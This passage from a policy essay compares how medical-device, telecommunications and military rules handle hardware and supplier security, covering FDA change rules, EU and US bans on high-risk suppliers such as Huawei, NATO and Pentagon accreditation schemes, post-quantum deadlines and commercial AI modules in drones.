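US law is meant to avoid requiring a new review for every patch. Under older FDA guidance on software changes, a maker usually needs no new 510(k) for a change that only strengthens security and has no other effect on the device. But FDA lists new encryption or authentication algorithms, new connections and a different update mechanism as changes that may affect security and may require an application. A maker that replaces weak encryption may therefore face more paperwork than one that leaves it in place.

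A maker can submit much less security documentation for a change that needs an application but is unlikely to affect security. FDA includes some algorithm changes in this group, provided the software's structure and connections stay the same. This makes sense for a corrected formula but fits AI less well, because retraining a model on new scans may introduce tampered data without changing the model's structure. FDA can still examine the change's effect on safety, and it says it will consider known security concerns for any type of change.

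The 2022 law that created section 524B also allows FDA to approve a plan for future changes. A maker could agree with FDA on how it will retrain and test a model, then release updates that follow the plan without a new application each time. This seems the best compromise for foreseeable changes, but makers can't describe attacks in the plan that nobody has discovered yet.

In the EU, a maker's notified body must approve certain changes to a certified device. EU guidance generally treats security updates as minor if they don't alter how the device works. The AI Act may give makers another reason to delay useful improvements after August 2028, because a substantial redesign would bring an older AI system under the Act's new duties. Makers might be particularly likely to delay while the meaning of "substantial" is unclear.

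Even when a patch needs no new approval, the device maker needs time to test it. After NVIDIA changed its Rowhammer advice in August 2026, a hospital could turn on error correction on its own server that day. For a scanner, the hospital would have to wait for the maker to confirm that the card still produced images on time with error correction slowing it down. Server updates may also have to wait, because the AI program's maker may have tested the program with only one version of the GPU driver.

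### Old devices without updates

Section 524B applies when a maker submits an application, so it doesn't automatically cover devices already in use. The Contec monitor, for example, came on the market around 2005, according to Englert, long before Congress wrote the section. Congress did preserve FDA's general authority over the security of devices that the agency approved or cleared before 29 December 2022. FDA can use that authority to act on an unsafe device, but a maker that has gone out of business can't patch it.

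FDA recommends that makers tell buyers when support will end, if they know or can predict the date. It also recommends that makers have a process for transferring the remaining risks to the hospital, and warn it that those risks will grow. Unlike the Cyber Resilience Act, section 524B sets no minimum support period, so a hospital's Wi-Fi router may come with a firmer commitment to updates than its scanner does.

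The hospital then has to choose between replacing a working device and isolating it. Replacement costs more at first and may mean retraining staff, but the Contec patch shows that isolation can create more work on the ward. An AI model on a separate server needs a connection to the scanner, so it would be useless if the hospital cut off the network completely.

A partial separation is often more practical. For hospitals that had to keep the Contec monitor connected, Claroty advised restricting its traffic to the hospital's own monitoring server. The same approach would let an old scanner send images to an internal AI server without reaching the internet. But someone has to maintain the firewall and notice when another department connects new equipment, which may be difficult for a small hospital. A legal minimum support period would shift some of this cost to makers, who would probably raise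 their prices to cover it.

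## Communications: rules on suppliers of network equipment

The strictest rules for telephone networks depend on who made the equipment, whereas FDA's warning about the Contec monitor concerned what the device did. Even if a base station passes every technical test, its owner may have to remove it because a foreign government could pressure the manufacturer. Regulators call such a manufacturer a high-risk supplier. The main examples are Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of mobile network equipment.

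A network supplier keeps much of its influence after the sale. A 5G network runs largely on software that the supplier regularly updates, and the supplier's engineers often have remote access for maintenance. They could add a back door long after the last inspection, and secure boot would not stop it.

### The EU's 5G toolbox

In January 2020, EU governments and the European Commission agreed on a "toolbox" of recommended measures for 5G networks. It includes technical measures, such as stricter access controls, and advice to avoid relying on one supplier. BISI's *EU’s Evolving Governance of High-Risk Telecom Technology* notes that the toolbox is not legally binding. The toolbox's most disputed recommendation is that governments assess each supplier's risk and keep high-risk suppliers out of the most sensitive parts of the network.

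A joint risk assessment from October 2019 had already graded those parts:

| Part of the network | What it does | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Identifies subscribers and directs their calls and data | Critical |
| Management and orchestration | Starts, moves and configures the network's software | Critical |
| Radio access network | Connects phones to the network through base stations | High |
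| Transport links | Carry traffic between base stations and the core | Moderate to high |

Someone who controls a mobile network's core can track subscribers or cut them off across a whole country, whereas one base station serves only the phones near it. But an operator has thousands of base stations and usually buys them from two or three suppliers. A faulty update that disabled all of one supplier's stations would do almost as much damage as an attacker in the core.

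The toolbox uses three kinds of criteria to assess a supplier's risk. The first is the likelihood that a non-EU government will interfere with the supplier, which depends on the supplier's ownership, its links to that government and whether courts or a parliament can restrain that government. The second is the supplier's ability to keep delivering, and the third is the quality of its products and security practices. A laboratory can measure only product quality, so a supplier can improve its engineering and still be high-risk.

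Governments have applied the toolbox unevenly. In June 2023, the Commission reported that 24 of the 27 member states had passed or were preparing laws to restrict suppliers, but only ten had imposed restrictions. That count is over three years old, and some governments have acted since. In July 2024, Germany agreed with its operators that they would remove Huawei and ZTE from their core networks by the end of 2026 and from the management systems of their radio networks by the end of 2029, but they could keep the antennas. Sweden had gone further in 2020 by excluding both companies from its new 5G networks, including the base stations.

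The Commission has backed the stricter governments. BISI quotes Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen as saying that Huawei and ZTE present "materially higher risks compared with other suppliers". None of this affects Huawei's phones and watches, which Europeans can still buy.

### The proposed EU law on suppliers

The Commission proposed binding rules on 20 January 2026, in a revision of the EU Cybersecurity Act. Charalambous and Michael (2026), in *The spotlight on suppliers*, call the proposal the natural next step after the toolbox. According to PV Tech's *EU’s revised cybersecurity law targets ‘high risk’ suppliers*, publication was delayed by a week, reportedly because officials and member states disagreed about the proposal's scope.

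The European Commission considered making the toolbox's restrictions compulsory for 5G, but chose a wider law covering the NIS 2 directive's 18 critical sectors, which include energy, transport and health. The law deals with what the Commission calls non-technical risks, mainly interference by foreign states.

The January text sets out this procedure:

1. The Commission or at least three member states request a joint risk assessment, which national authorities have to finish within six months. In urgent cases, the Commission can carry out its own assessment after consulting the member states.
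2. If a country appears to pose a "serious and structural" risk to supply chains, the Commission checks the evidence and may formally designate it.
3. The Commission identifies the key assets in a sector, meaning the equipment whose failure or misuse would do the most harm.
4. It decides what operators must do about those assets, after considering the cost and the alternatives on the market.
5. If it chooses a ban, it publishes a list of the suppliers that the designated country or its companies and citizens control.

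For communications, the law itself lists the key assets and bans high-risk suppliers from them, so steps 3 and 4 are unnecessary. A hospital would face a ban only if the Commission completed the whole procedure for the health sector. Communications therefore has stricter rules than healthcare, although both are critical sectors.

In deciding whether to designate a country, the Commission would consider whether its laws make companies report security flaws to the state before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has had such a rule since 2021. A government that learns of flaws early can use them for attacks before the maker has a fix. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires reports only once an attacker has used a flaw, which reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. The Commission would also consider hacking campaigns run from the country and whether independent courts there can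 correct abuses.

The definition of control is broad. According to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 mechanism to restrict high risk ICT suppliers* (2026), it includes "decisive influence" through intermediate companies, and a supplier also meets it if its executive management is in the designated country. A Chinese company couldn't escape the list by selling through a subsidiary in Hungary. If a supplier doesn't answer questions about its ownership in time, the Commission may assume that the designated country controls it.

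#### What a listing would mean

Mobile operators would have to remove a listed supplier's components from key assets within 36 months of the list's publication. The Commission would set the periods for fixed and satellite networks later. Because the law regulates what operators use, an operator that broke the ban could face a fine of up to 7% of its worldwide turnover.

Listed suppliers would also lose access to EU funding and public contracts for key assets, and they could no longer hold European cybersecurity certificates. The ban on certificates could also affect consumer products. If the Commission made certification compulsory for secure elements under the Cyber Resilience Act, a listed company apparently couldn't sell secure elements in the EU, even for use in loyalty cards.

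The Commission could choose milder measures in the other sectors, such as requiring operators to disable remote access, separate parts of a network, use more than one supplier or have outsiders test the hardware and software. These measures leave the equipment in place, so they are probably much cheaper than a ban, but someone has to keep checking that they work.

A supplier could apply for an exemption by providing clear evidence that the foreign state cannot interfere. The law firm CMS expects this condition to be difficult to meet (*The CSA2 digital sovereignty or protectionism*). It may be impossible for a company whose home government can order it to cooperate in secret, since the company can't prove that it would refuse.

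### Objections and negotiations

Operators object mainly to the cost. *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (Science and Technology Daily, 2026) reports that the chief executives of 17 European operators warned that removing equipment could use up the money for building 5G and 6G networks and disrupt services. The Chinese state owns the newspaper and has an obvious interest in the story, but the European Commission's own figures support the operators' concern. The Commission estimates that removal could cost mobile operators €3.4 billion to €4.3 billion a year for five years, roughly €17 billion to €21 billion in total. It also expects simpler security rules to save businesses up to €15.3 billion over five years, but those savings would go to companies in many sectors, while the operators would pay for the removal.

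Estimates for the wider economy are less certain. Xinhua's *EU cybersecurity revision could cost the Netherlands up to 2.2 bln euros* (2026) describes a study that SEO Amsterdam Economics did for a Dutch business council for trade with China. The study estimates the cost to Dutch businesses at between €290 million and €2.2 billion in the first year. The range is wide, presumably because nobody knows yet which suppliers and equipment a ban would cover.

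In a letter to parliament in June, the Dutch justice minister said the criteria for designating countries and suppliers were not clear enough. Europe's national domain registries, which run internet addresses such as those ending in .nl, generally support the law. CircleID's *CENTR Warns Against Excessive Burdens in EU Cybersecurity Overhaul* reports their concern that the supplier restrictions could weaken the infrastructure the law is supposed to protect.

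At the World Trade Organization in June 2026, China asked the EU to delete or substantially change the provisions on countries and high-risk suppliers, according to *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026) in Global Times, another state outlet. Xinhua's *Chinese business community says proposed EU rules go beyond security needs* (2026) reports that China's trade promotion council called in July for rules based on technology and performance. The council is right that the proposal treats equally secure products differently. But the Commission wants to reduce the risk that a government will later force a company to misuse its access, and a performance test can't show whether that will happen.

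EU governments have softened the proposal in two ways. They suggested a more flexible removal deadline that takes into account the security risk, the state of the network and the available alternatives (Telecompaper, *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*). In late November, they reportedly dropped the power to designate countries because they feared economic retaliation from China (Kitson, 2026, *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*, citing Politico). Kitson adds that the governments want to keep the power to ban individual companies' equipment. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) concludes that Huawei could still face restrictions.

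The change matters because most bans in the January text follow from a country's designation. The text separately allows a ban on a single company, but only in exceptional circumstances and if the company's equipment significantly threatens at least three member states. Unless negotiators rewrite that provision, the Commission would have to make a new case for each company. This would be fairer to suppliers, which could respond to evidence about themselves, but slower. A ban on Huawei also would not cover the next Chinese company to enter the market, unless Huawei controlled it.

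Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, told reporters that the change was a mistake. As of early December 2026, Parliament and the member states still had to agree on a final text, so the toolbox remained the EU's only common policy on 5G suppliers.

### The US Covered List and home routers

The United States has a binding list of suppliers, the Covered List, which directly affects consumers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) published the first version in March 2021. It named Huawei, ZTE and three Chinese makers of cameras and two-way radios. The FCC can add a company or a type of product only after Congress or a national security agency has found that it poses an unacceptable risk.

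At first, the list mainly prevented operators from spending federal subsidies on this equipment. In November 2022, the FCC also stopped authorising new models of it. Almost every device that emits radio signals needs this authorisation before a company can import or sell it in the United States, so companies could no longer sell new models to households or operators.

In March 2026, the FCC extended the list to home routers produced in any foreign country. The terms at the time of the announcement were:

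- The listing covers routers that are mainly intended for homes and that customers can install themselves.
- "Production" includes design and assembly, so an American brand with a factory in Taiwan or Vietnam is also affected.
- New models can't get authorisation unless the defence or homeland security department grants a conditional approval.
- Shops may continue to sell models that the FCC had already authorised, and households may keep the routers they own.

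The official justification was that state-backed hackers had used home routers to hide attacks on American infrastructure. A weak home router can therefore endanger a critical sector, even though its owner may never notice. This is a good argument against permanently holding consumer hardware to looser rules.

The attacks are a weaker argument for a rule based on the place of production, because the hackers mostly exploited old routers that no longer received updates, some of them from American companies. The listing leaves those routers in people's homes and may make their replacements more expensive. It could also have interrupted updates for newer models, because FCC rules restrict changes to listed equipment. The agency had to issue a temporary waiver so that makers could keep fixing security flaws.

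The rules come close to treating consumer products more strictly than critical sectors. A hospital can buy a new professional router from a foreign factory if its maker is not on the list, while a household can't buy a new home model from the same factory without special approval. In the EU, both routers would be in class I of the Cyber Resilience Act, whoever made them.

### Britain's removal of Huawei

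Britain shows how long a removal takes, even in a country with one government and four large mobile operators.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2020 | The government bars Huawei from the core and limits it to 35% of the radio network |
| July 2020 | The government decides to remove Huawei from 5G completely |
| End of 2020 | Operators must stop buying new Huawei 5G equipment |
| October 2022 | The government issues legally binding orders to 35 companies |
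| End of 2023 | Operators must have removed Huawei from the core |
| End of 2027 | Operators must have removed Huawei from 5G |

In 2020 the government estimated that its decisions would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. BT, the largest operator, estimated its own share of the cost at about £500 million. The government first set the deadline for the core at January 2023, but postponed it by eleven months because operators warned of disruption to their customers.

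Britain changed its policy on Huawei in July 2020 because of a US export rule issued two months earlier, which cut the company off from chips made with American technology. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had studied Huawei's equipment for years and thought it could manage the risk. No one had found a new flaw in the equipment, but the centre concluded that it could no longer manage the risk if Huawei had to redesign its products around unfamiliar chips.

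### AI chips in base stations

Base stations may soon contain the same kind of accelerators as data centres. A phone's signal reaches the antenna weakened and mixed with echoes. The base station has to estimate how the surroundings distorted the signal, reverse the distortion and correct the remaining errors within a few milliseconds. This requires repeating the same arithmetic on large blocks of numbers, which GPUs do well. Most base stations currently use custom chips for this work.

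In October 2025, NVIDIA announced it would invest $1 billion in Nokia, the Finnish network supplier. They plan base-station computers that process radio signals and run AI models on NVIDIA chips. The operator T-Mobile US agreed to test them from 2026. SoftBank in Japan has developed a similar system. Ericsson, Nokia's Swedish rival, has been more cautious and still relies largely on its own chips for radio processing.

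Operators are interested in GPUs partly because they build networks for the busiest hour, which leaves much of the hardware idle at night. An operator with GPUs in its base stations could rent out the spare capacity to run AI models for nearby cameras, cars or robots.

If an operator rented out capacity on the chip that connects phone calls, strangers' programs would run on that chip, which would open the base station to Rowhammer attacks. A memory error that stopped the whole card, as in the GPUThor experiments, would interrupt phone service, including emergency calls. Data-centre cards can limit the damage from such an error, so the choice of card would matter a great deal. The operator could also avoid the problem by using separate chips for radio and for customers' programs, but it would lose some of the savings that make sharing a chip attractive.

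Supplier rules would address only part of the risk. The EU proposal would ban a listed supplier's components even inside another company's product, so Nokia couldn't put a Huawei AI chip in a base station's key assets. But the United States is very unlikely to count as a high-risk country, so an NVIDIA chip would pass without any check of its memory, tamper resistance or settings, even if it were in a roadside cabinet that an intruder could open in minutes.

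AI chips would also create a new dependence. If several network suppliers chose NVIDIA, an operator could buy from two of them and still have the same chip, driver and flaws throughout its network. European operators would also depend on US export policy for replacements. Access Partnership's *Protecting the ICT supply chain* says the European Parliament may ask for sovereignty requirements in the new law if tensions with the Trump administration continue. These would be hard to meet for accelerators because no European company makes a comparable chip in large numbers.

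### What testing can show

Britain has probably tested Huawei's network equipment more thoroughly than any other country has. In 2010, the company opened an evaluation centre in Banbury, where security-cleared staff examined its source code and hardware. Huawei paid for the centre, and British officials led the board that supervised it.

The centre found many flaws. In 2019, the board reported serious problems in Huawei's software engineering and could give only limited assurance that operators could manage the risks in the long term. It attributed the flaws to poor engineering, not interference by the Chinese state. Operators could use these findings to ask for repairs.

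The most basic difficulty was matching the code to the product. A program translates source code into the instructions that a machine runs. The centre had trouble reproducing this translation exactly, so it often couldn't confirm that the code it had studied was the code used in British networks. Any match it confirmed would have held only until the next update.

Testing is good at finding mistakes and can sometimes find a back door, as CISA's did in the Contec monitor. It can't show that a product with millions of lines of code has no back door, or predict what a supplier will do in a future conflict. These limits are the best argument for supplier bans, because a government that waits for proof of sabotage might not get it until the network fails.

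### What a ban costs and leaves unsolved

Removing a supplier doesn't keep out hackers who attack other companies' equipment. In 2024, US officials disclosed that Salt Typhoon, a group linked to the Chinese state, had broken into at least nine American telephone companies and copied call records. The largest of these companies used hardly any Huawei equipment. The hackers relied largely on stolen passwords and known flaws in routers, including some made by the American company Cisco. Better patching would have done more to stop them than a supplier ban.

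Removing equipment takes money that could be spent on improving it. American operators asked for far more than Congress had set aside to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment in smaller networks. The FCC calculated that the programme needed $4.98 billion, but it had only $1.9 billion until Congress approved the rest in December 2024. Many rural operators had to wait years with equipment they were supposed to remove and had little reason to improve.

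A ban also leaves operators with fewer suppliers. In most of Europe, the realistic alternatives to Huawei and ZTE for a large radio network are Ericsson, Nokia and, to a lesser extent, Samsung. In December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson's software cut off mobile data for roughly a day on the British operator O2's network, which served about 32 million people. SoftBank customers in Japan lost service the same day for the same reason. An operator that replaces one of its two suppliers with more equipment from the other reduces the risk of foreign interference but makes an accident like this one worse.

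The case for a ban is strongest in the core and the management systems, where a hostile supplier could do the most harm and there is relatively little equipment to replace. It is weaker for base stations, which account for most of the cost. The benefit of banning a supplier there depends mainly on how likely China is to use it to disable European networks in a crisis. A government that considers this unlikely could block remote access, test updates before installing them and replace the old stations when they wear out. That would take too long for a government that expects a crisis within a few years.

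## The military: accredited hardware and ordinary commercial chips

Armed forces can demand more than a telephone regulator can because they buy the equipment. A defence ministry can write security requirements into a contract, then refuse to switch the equipment on until a security official approves it. This approval, called accreditation, applies to a specific system in a specific place. The security tier usually depends on how secret the data are and how badly a failure would hurt the mission.

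The same chip can fall into different tiers depending on whether it is graded by the secrecy of its data or the importance of its mission. A server that analyses secret satellite images for a training course needs strong protection against spies, but the course can wait if the server breaks down. A chip in an air-defence radar may hold few secrets, but people could die if it stops. NATO's published rules mostly grade by secrecy, while the US rules for military chips mostly grade by mission.

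### NATO's catalogue of security products

NATO publishes a catalogue of "Security Enforcing Products" that its members and its own staff can buy. These are hardware or software products that perform a security function, such as encryption. Four categories need specific approval from a national authority in a member country: operating systems, products that protect a network's boundary, cryptographic equipment and equipment that limits signal leakage. NATO relies on national authorities to vouch for anything its own evaluation body hasn't examined.

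An entry can state the maximum secrecy level of the data a product may handle. NATO's *CF 109*, for example, lists an encryption product from the Italian company Leonardo for COSMIC TOP SECRET, the alliance's highest classification.

An AI accelerator that only runs a model probably doesn't belong in the catalogue, because it enforces no security for anything else. Someone building an AI system for secret information would look there for the firewall and encryption device around the accelerator, but the accelerator can be an ordinary commercial part. NATO's *Technical and Implementation Directive on Introducing Secure Systems and Solutions* (2021) covers introducing commercial off-the-shelf products into secure systems, so NATO does not exclude them in principle.

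The catalogue is also incomplete. NATO warns visitors that it is slow to answer queries and has a backlog of approved products to add. An unlisted product hasn't necessarily been rejected. The catalogue serves only NATO and its members' authorities, since the alliance has no power over what hospitals or households buy.

### Three levels of protection against leaking signals

Electronic equipment gives off weak radio waves as the currents inside it change. An eavesdropper with a sensitive receiver may be able to reconstruct what a screen displays or a cable carries without touching either. Protection against this is called TEMPEST. NATO's standard for it is SDIP-27, which NATO (2010) lists among the references for its product catalogue.

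The exact emission limits are secret, so most public descriptions come from companies that sell the equipment. Test & Measurement Tips, a trade site, says the standard has three levels, with Level A the strictest. Interelectronix, a touchscreen maker, gives the distances for the other two levels.

| Level | Where the eavesdropper is assumed to be | NATO zone |
|---|---|---|
| A | Almost next to the equipment, at about 1 metre | 0 |
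| B | At least 20 metres away | 1 |
| C | At least 100 metres away | 2 |

A Level C computer in the middle of a guarded base may be as safe as a Level A computer beside a public street. Walls also add protection because they weaken the signal. The standard therefore accounts for a product's surroundings, which the EU's Cyber Resilience Act does only through the maker's own risk assessment.

Commercial products can reach these levels. Lightware, which makes video equipment, has had several devices certified to Level B. For a rack of AI servers, shielding the room is probably more practical than redesigning every server. A small drone gains little from meeting any of the levels, because it usually has to transmit by radio anyway.

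### NATO's isolated cloud

In November 2025, Google Cloud (2025) announced a multi-million-dollar contract with the agency that runs NATO's communications and computer systems. The contract is for the Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre in Bydgoszcz, Poland, where NATO and Ukraine study the lessons of the war. Britain's Ministry of Defence had signed a similar contract several months earlier, according to Computer Weekly's *Google wins multimillion-pound contract to supply sovereign cloud services to Nato*.

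Google Distributed Cloud comes in an "air-gapped" version, which has no connection to the internet or to Google. The customer runs commercial cloud software, including tools for running AI models, on machines inside its own secure building. Google sells the product with NVIDIA accelerators, so the chips may be much the same as those in a civilian data centre.

Isolation makes several of the weaknesses that researchers found in such chips harder to exploit. Outsiders cannot rent time on the GPU to run a Rowhammer attack, and guards make it hard to attach an interposer to the memory. An insider could still carry out either attack, and NATO still depends on Google and the chipmaker for updates. Someone has to carry each update across the air gap, which gives staff a chance to test it first but also leaves known flaws unpatched for longer.

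Most hospitals could not copy this arrangement, because it requires a secure building and cleared staff, and because a hospital's AI server has to exchange data with scanners, clinics and outside laboratories. Even NATO members have "little consensus" on what makes a cloud sovereign, according to an expert quoted in RUSI's *Ukraine-NATO training and analysis team gets classified, AI-enabled Google Cloud* (2025), who also calls the compliance burden "incredibly high". The expert adds that these differences delay purchases and make it harder for systems to work together.

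### Trusted suppliers in the United States

Since 2004, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has run a programme of "trusted" suppliers to control where its chips come from. The Defense Microelectronics Activity, a Pentagon agency, checks companies' people, buildings and computer systems before accrediting them for particular stages of the work, such as design, manufacture, packaging or testing. Military programmes must use these suppliers for chips made to order for military use, unless they get a waiver.

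This approach is hard to apply to AI accelerators. The first trusted factories belonged to IBM. GlobalFoundries took them over in 2015 and stopped developing the most advanced manufacturing processes in 2018. TSMC makes the H100 in Taiwan, mainly for civilian customers. The rule doesn't require a trusted factory for the H100, because it is a standard commercial product and not a chip made to order. If the military required trusted factories for every chip, it would have to accept much slower AI.

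The Pentagon has therefore added a second method, hardware assurance, which assesses how much evidence there is that an adversary has not altered a chip. *DoD Microelectronics* (2022), a report from the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, defines three levels of assurance according to the damage a failure would cause.

| Level | If the system fails | Essential military capabilities |
|---|---|---|
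| 1 | The government loses a meaningful capability | Remain available |
| 2 | The consequences are grave | May suffer, but backups can take over |
| 3 | The consequences are extremely grave and may threaten the government's existence | Stop, and the failure may spread to many other systems |

A higher level also means defending against more determined attackers. The attacks in the report range from those that need one easy point of access, public technology and few resources to those that a nation would have to make a priority.

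A programme grades its chips in four steps:

1. The official in charge of the programme sets the level for the whole system, such as an aircraft.
2. Engineers identify the critical components and give each of them the system's level.
3. They lower the level of components whose failure would matter less. In a level 3 aircraft, a component that could cause only an acceptable loss of performance drops to level 2.
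4. They apply the protections that NSA recommends for each component's level.

In the third step, a component can't have a lower level than another component that trusts it or shares an unfiltered connection with it. NSA gives the example of a part that distributes power, which may be simple and hold no secrets but could bring down the whole system. The same applies to an AI module that recognises objects in an aircraft's camera images. The crew may be able to fly without it, but if it can send unchecked commands to the flight computer, it needs the same level as the flight computer.

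This tier system is the most convincing among the rules so far because it starts from the harm and works down to the individual chip. A hospital could use the same steps to separate the chip that controls a ventilator from the one that draws its display.

The method has gaps for AI hardware. According to NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance*, it covers custom chips, including single-application chips and chips that users can reprogram. NSA's 2022 report lists guides for commercial off-the-shelf parts among those "available and anticipated", but the three levels were written for custom chips.

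In August 2026, the NSA published a catalogue of threats to application-specific chips and a guide to protecting them at level 1, the first of three planned guides. According to Rambus, which sells security technology for chips, the guidance still starts with accredited suppliers and adds checks for any stage of production they don't cover. The guidance considers tampering at every stage from the first design requirements to delivery, but it focuses on packages with a single piece of silicon and leaves out the firmware and software that run on the chip. An H100 package combines the GPU with several stacks of memory, so even a custom chip built the same way would fall outside the guide's main scope.

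### The ban on certain Chinese chips

From 23 December 2027, US federal agencies may not buy electronics that contain chips from three Chinese companies: SMIC, which manufactures chips for other firms, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Congress ordered this in section 5949 of the defence act for 2023. The Defense and Commerce departments can add companies they find are linked to the government of a country of concern, such as China or Russia.

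The FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026) proposes the detailed purchasing rules. The council, which writes the rules for federal contracts, published the proposal in February and took comments until 20 April. It had apparently not issued a final version by early December 2026, but the law itself sets the starting date.

The ban has two tiers:

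- For all agencies, the product must not contain a banned chip.
- For critical systems, the product also must not use another product that contains one.

Critical systems include weapons and military command and intelligence systems, but not payroll or routine logistics. The council gives the example of a ground station that controls a drone containing a banned chip. An agency can't buy that ground station for a critical system, even if every chip in the station itself is acceptable.

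Since the first tier covers every federal agency, a hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs could not buy a new scanner with CXMT memory, but a private hospital could. This difference exists because Congress can easily set conditions on what the government buys.

A company that sells to the government would have to make a "reasonable inquiry" into its chips and certify the result. It could rely on information from its suppliers and would not have to open up the product. If it later found or suspected a banned chip, it would have 72 hours to report it. The law allows up to 60 days, but the council argues that agencies can do more about a threat if they hear of it quickly.

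The rule would apply even to very small purchases, with several exceptions:

- Agencies can keep equipment they already have, and buy spare parts for it.
- Commercial products with no alternative source are exempt until 23 December 2028.
- Most commercial services are exempt, such as hotel stays, but not computing and telecommunications.
- The head of an agency can grant renewable waivers of up to two years if no acceptable product is available at a reasonable price and national security would not suffer.

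The council estimates the total cost at about $1.9 billion over ten years, including $530 million in the first year. It expects 45,900 main contractors and 229,500 subcontractors to file certificates each year. Many of them will know little about the memory chips inside the parts they bought, so the quality of the evidence will probably vary a lot.

One duty extends beyond government purchases. A contractor that is a covered chip company would have to tell its other customers about the banned chips in its products. A private hospital, for example, might learn that a product contains banned chips but could still buy it.

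### The security framework for military AI

Section 1513 of the 2026 defence act, which became law in December 2025, requires the defence secretary to create a security framework specifically for AI (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). The framework must set cyber and physical security standards for AI systems that the department acquires, with stricter standards where theft or tampering could do more harm. The most capable systems come first, and their contractors would have to provide protection similar to that of national security systems, the government's term for its most sensitive military and intelligence computers.

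The law lists source code, training data and model weights among the things to protect. It does not name chips, but the framework must cover counterfeit parts, tampering and physical security. A contractor that hosts a leading model for the military would therefore have to consider the security of its servers. Outside the armed forces, companies and researchers have proposed security levels for AI data centres, but no law requires them.

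The department must also weigh these protections against how much they would slow AI development. Security laws rarely require this, and it gives officials a reason to keep the top tier small.

Progress on the framework has been slow. *CMMC for AI?* (2026), by the law firm Crowell, points out that the law sets a deadline of 16 June 2026 for a status update to Congress but none for the framework itself. The Washington Examiner's *Binders won't stop bullets* notes that the date has passed. The department did not appear to have published the framework by early December.

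A companion provision, section 1512, required a security policy for military AI within 180 days and a report on threats and protections by 31 August 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). The Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* adds that the underlying review had to identify gaps and consider commercial tools that protect AI systems while they run.

The framework is also supposed to build on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks how well contractors protect sensitive military information. The department has since suspended the scheme's second phase, which would have required many contractors to get a certificate from an outside assessor starting on 10 November 2026. It announced the suspension in July in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (Department of War, 2026), saying that the costs were driving innovative companies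 out of defence work.

Contractors must still follow the same security standard, but most of them now assess themselves, with government checks in selected cases, so there is less assurance that they comply. In October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that a task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps to address CMMC's long-standing problems. Until the department decides what CMMC will become, there is little to build the AI framework on.

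### Deadlines for quantum-resistant cryptography

Most secure connections and software signatures rely on mathematical problems that today's computers can't solve in a reasonable time. A large enough quantum computer could solve some of these problems, which would let an attacker read messages recorded years earlier or forge a manufacturer's signature on firmware. Governments have therefore told organisations to move to methods designed to resist quantum attacks, and military systems have the earliest deadlines.

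| Systems | Deadline |
|---|---|
| US national security systems | New purchases must support the new methods from 1 January 2027. Equipment that can't support them must go by the end of 2030, and their use becomes compulsory by the end of 2031, with some exceptions |
| EU, high-risk uses | End of 2030 |
| EU, medium-risk uses | End of 2035 |
| EU, low-risk uses | As many as feasible by the end of 2035 |

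The American dates come from CNSA 2.0, the NSA's plan for these systems. The European dates come from a non-binding roadmap that national authorities agreed on in June 2025. The EU bases its tiers on risk, so a hospital archive that must stay private for decades could have the same deadline as a government network.

The first American deadline is less than a month away. It matters a great deal for chips because the code that checks a chip's first signature at startup is often fixed in the silicon. This prevents tampering, but it also means no update can add a new method of checking signatures. If a hospital or an army buys such a chip in 2026 and keeps it for fifteen years, an attacker may eventually be able to bypass its secure boot.

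The subject became more urgent in the weeks before that deadline, after Anthropic published a quantum attack on 30 November 2026 on some problems related to those behind the new methods. A panel of cryptographers concluded in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the American standards. The panel expects the attack to improve but still advised organisations to continue the move to the new methods. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

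US officials urged a faster switch that week because of unpublished discoveries about cryptography already in use, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that these discoveries were separate from Anthropic's.

Because the discoveries are unpublished, a hospital can't tell which of its devices they affect. Together, the two events are a reason to prefer hardware whose cryptography can be updated. A certificate for one method is less useful if that method may need replacing within a few years. But a chip that accepts new cryptographic code also needs a reliable way to reject malicious code, so the ability to update has to be designed in from the start.

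### Commercial modules in the war in Ukraine

Many of the AI chips now in combat have not been through any of these procedures. Both Russia and Ukraine put small commercial computers in drones, mainly because of jamming. A drone often loses its pilot's radio signal near the target, but an onboard computer can recognise the target in the camera image and fly the drone the rest of the way. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar (2025) estimates that autonomous navigation can raise the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to around 70–80%.

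NVIDIA's Jetson modules suit this work. They are circuit boards about the size of a bank card, built for robots, cameras and student projects. A development kit with one of the smaller models costs about $250. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service reported finding a Jetson Orin in the V2U, a Russian attack drone that searches for targets by itself. The module was in a small computer from the Chinese company Leetop. Ukrainian officials have also reported Jetson modules in a version of the Shahed, the long-range drone that Russia uses against cities.

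US performance limits do not restrict these modules. The small Orin model performs about 33 trillion 8-bit operations per second, not counting the gain from skipping zeros, so its TPP is about 33 × 8 = 264, far below the limit of 4,800 for chips not sold for data centres. Separate sanctions forbid exporting this kind of electronics to Russia at any speed, but anyone can buy a Jetson from a shop in a third country and post it to Russia. The location checks in the Chip Security Act would not cover Jetsons either.

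Stricter security for military chips can't solve this problem, because a tamper-resistant casing protects an army's own drones without affecting the enemy's. If NVIDIA made every Jetson harder to attack, the change would also protect the Russian drones that use them.

### When expendable hardware can have a lower tier

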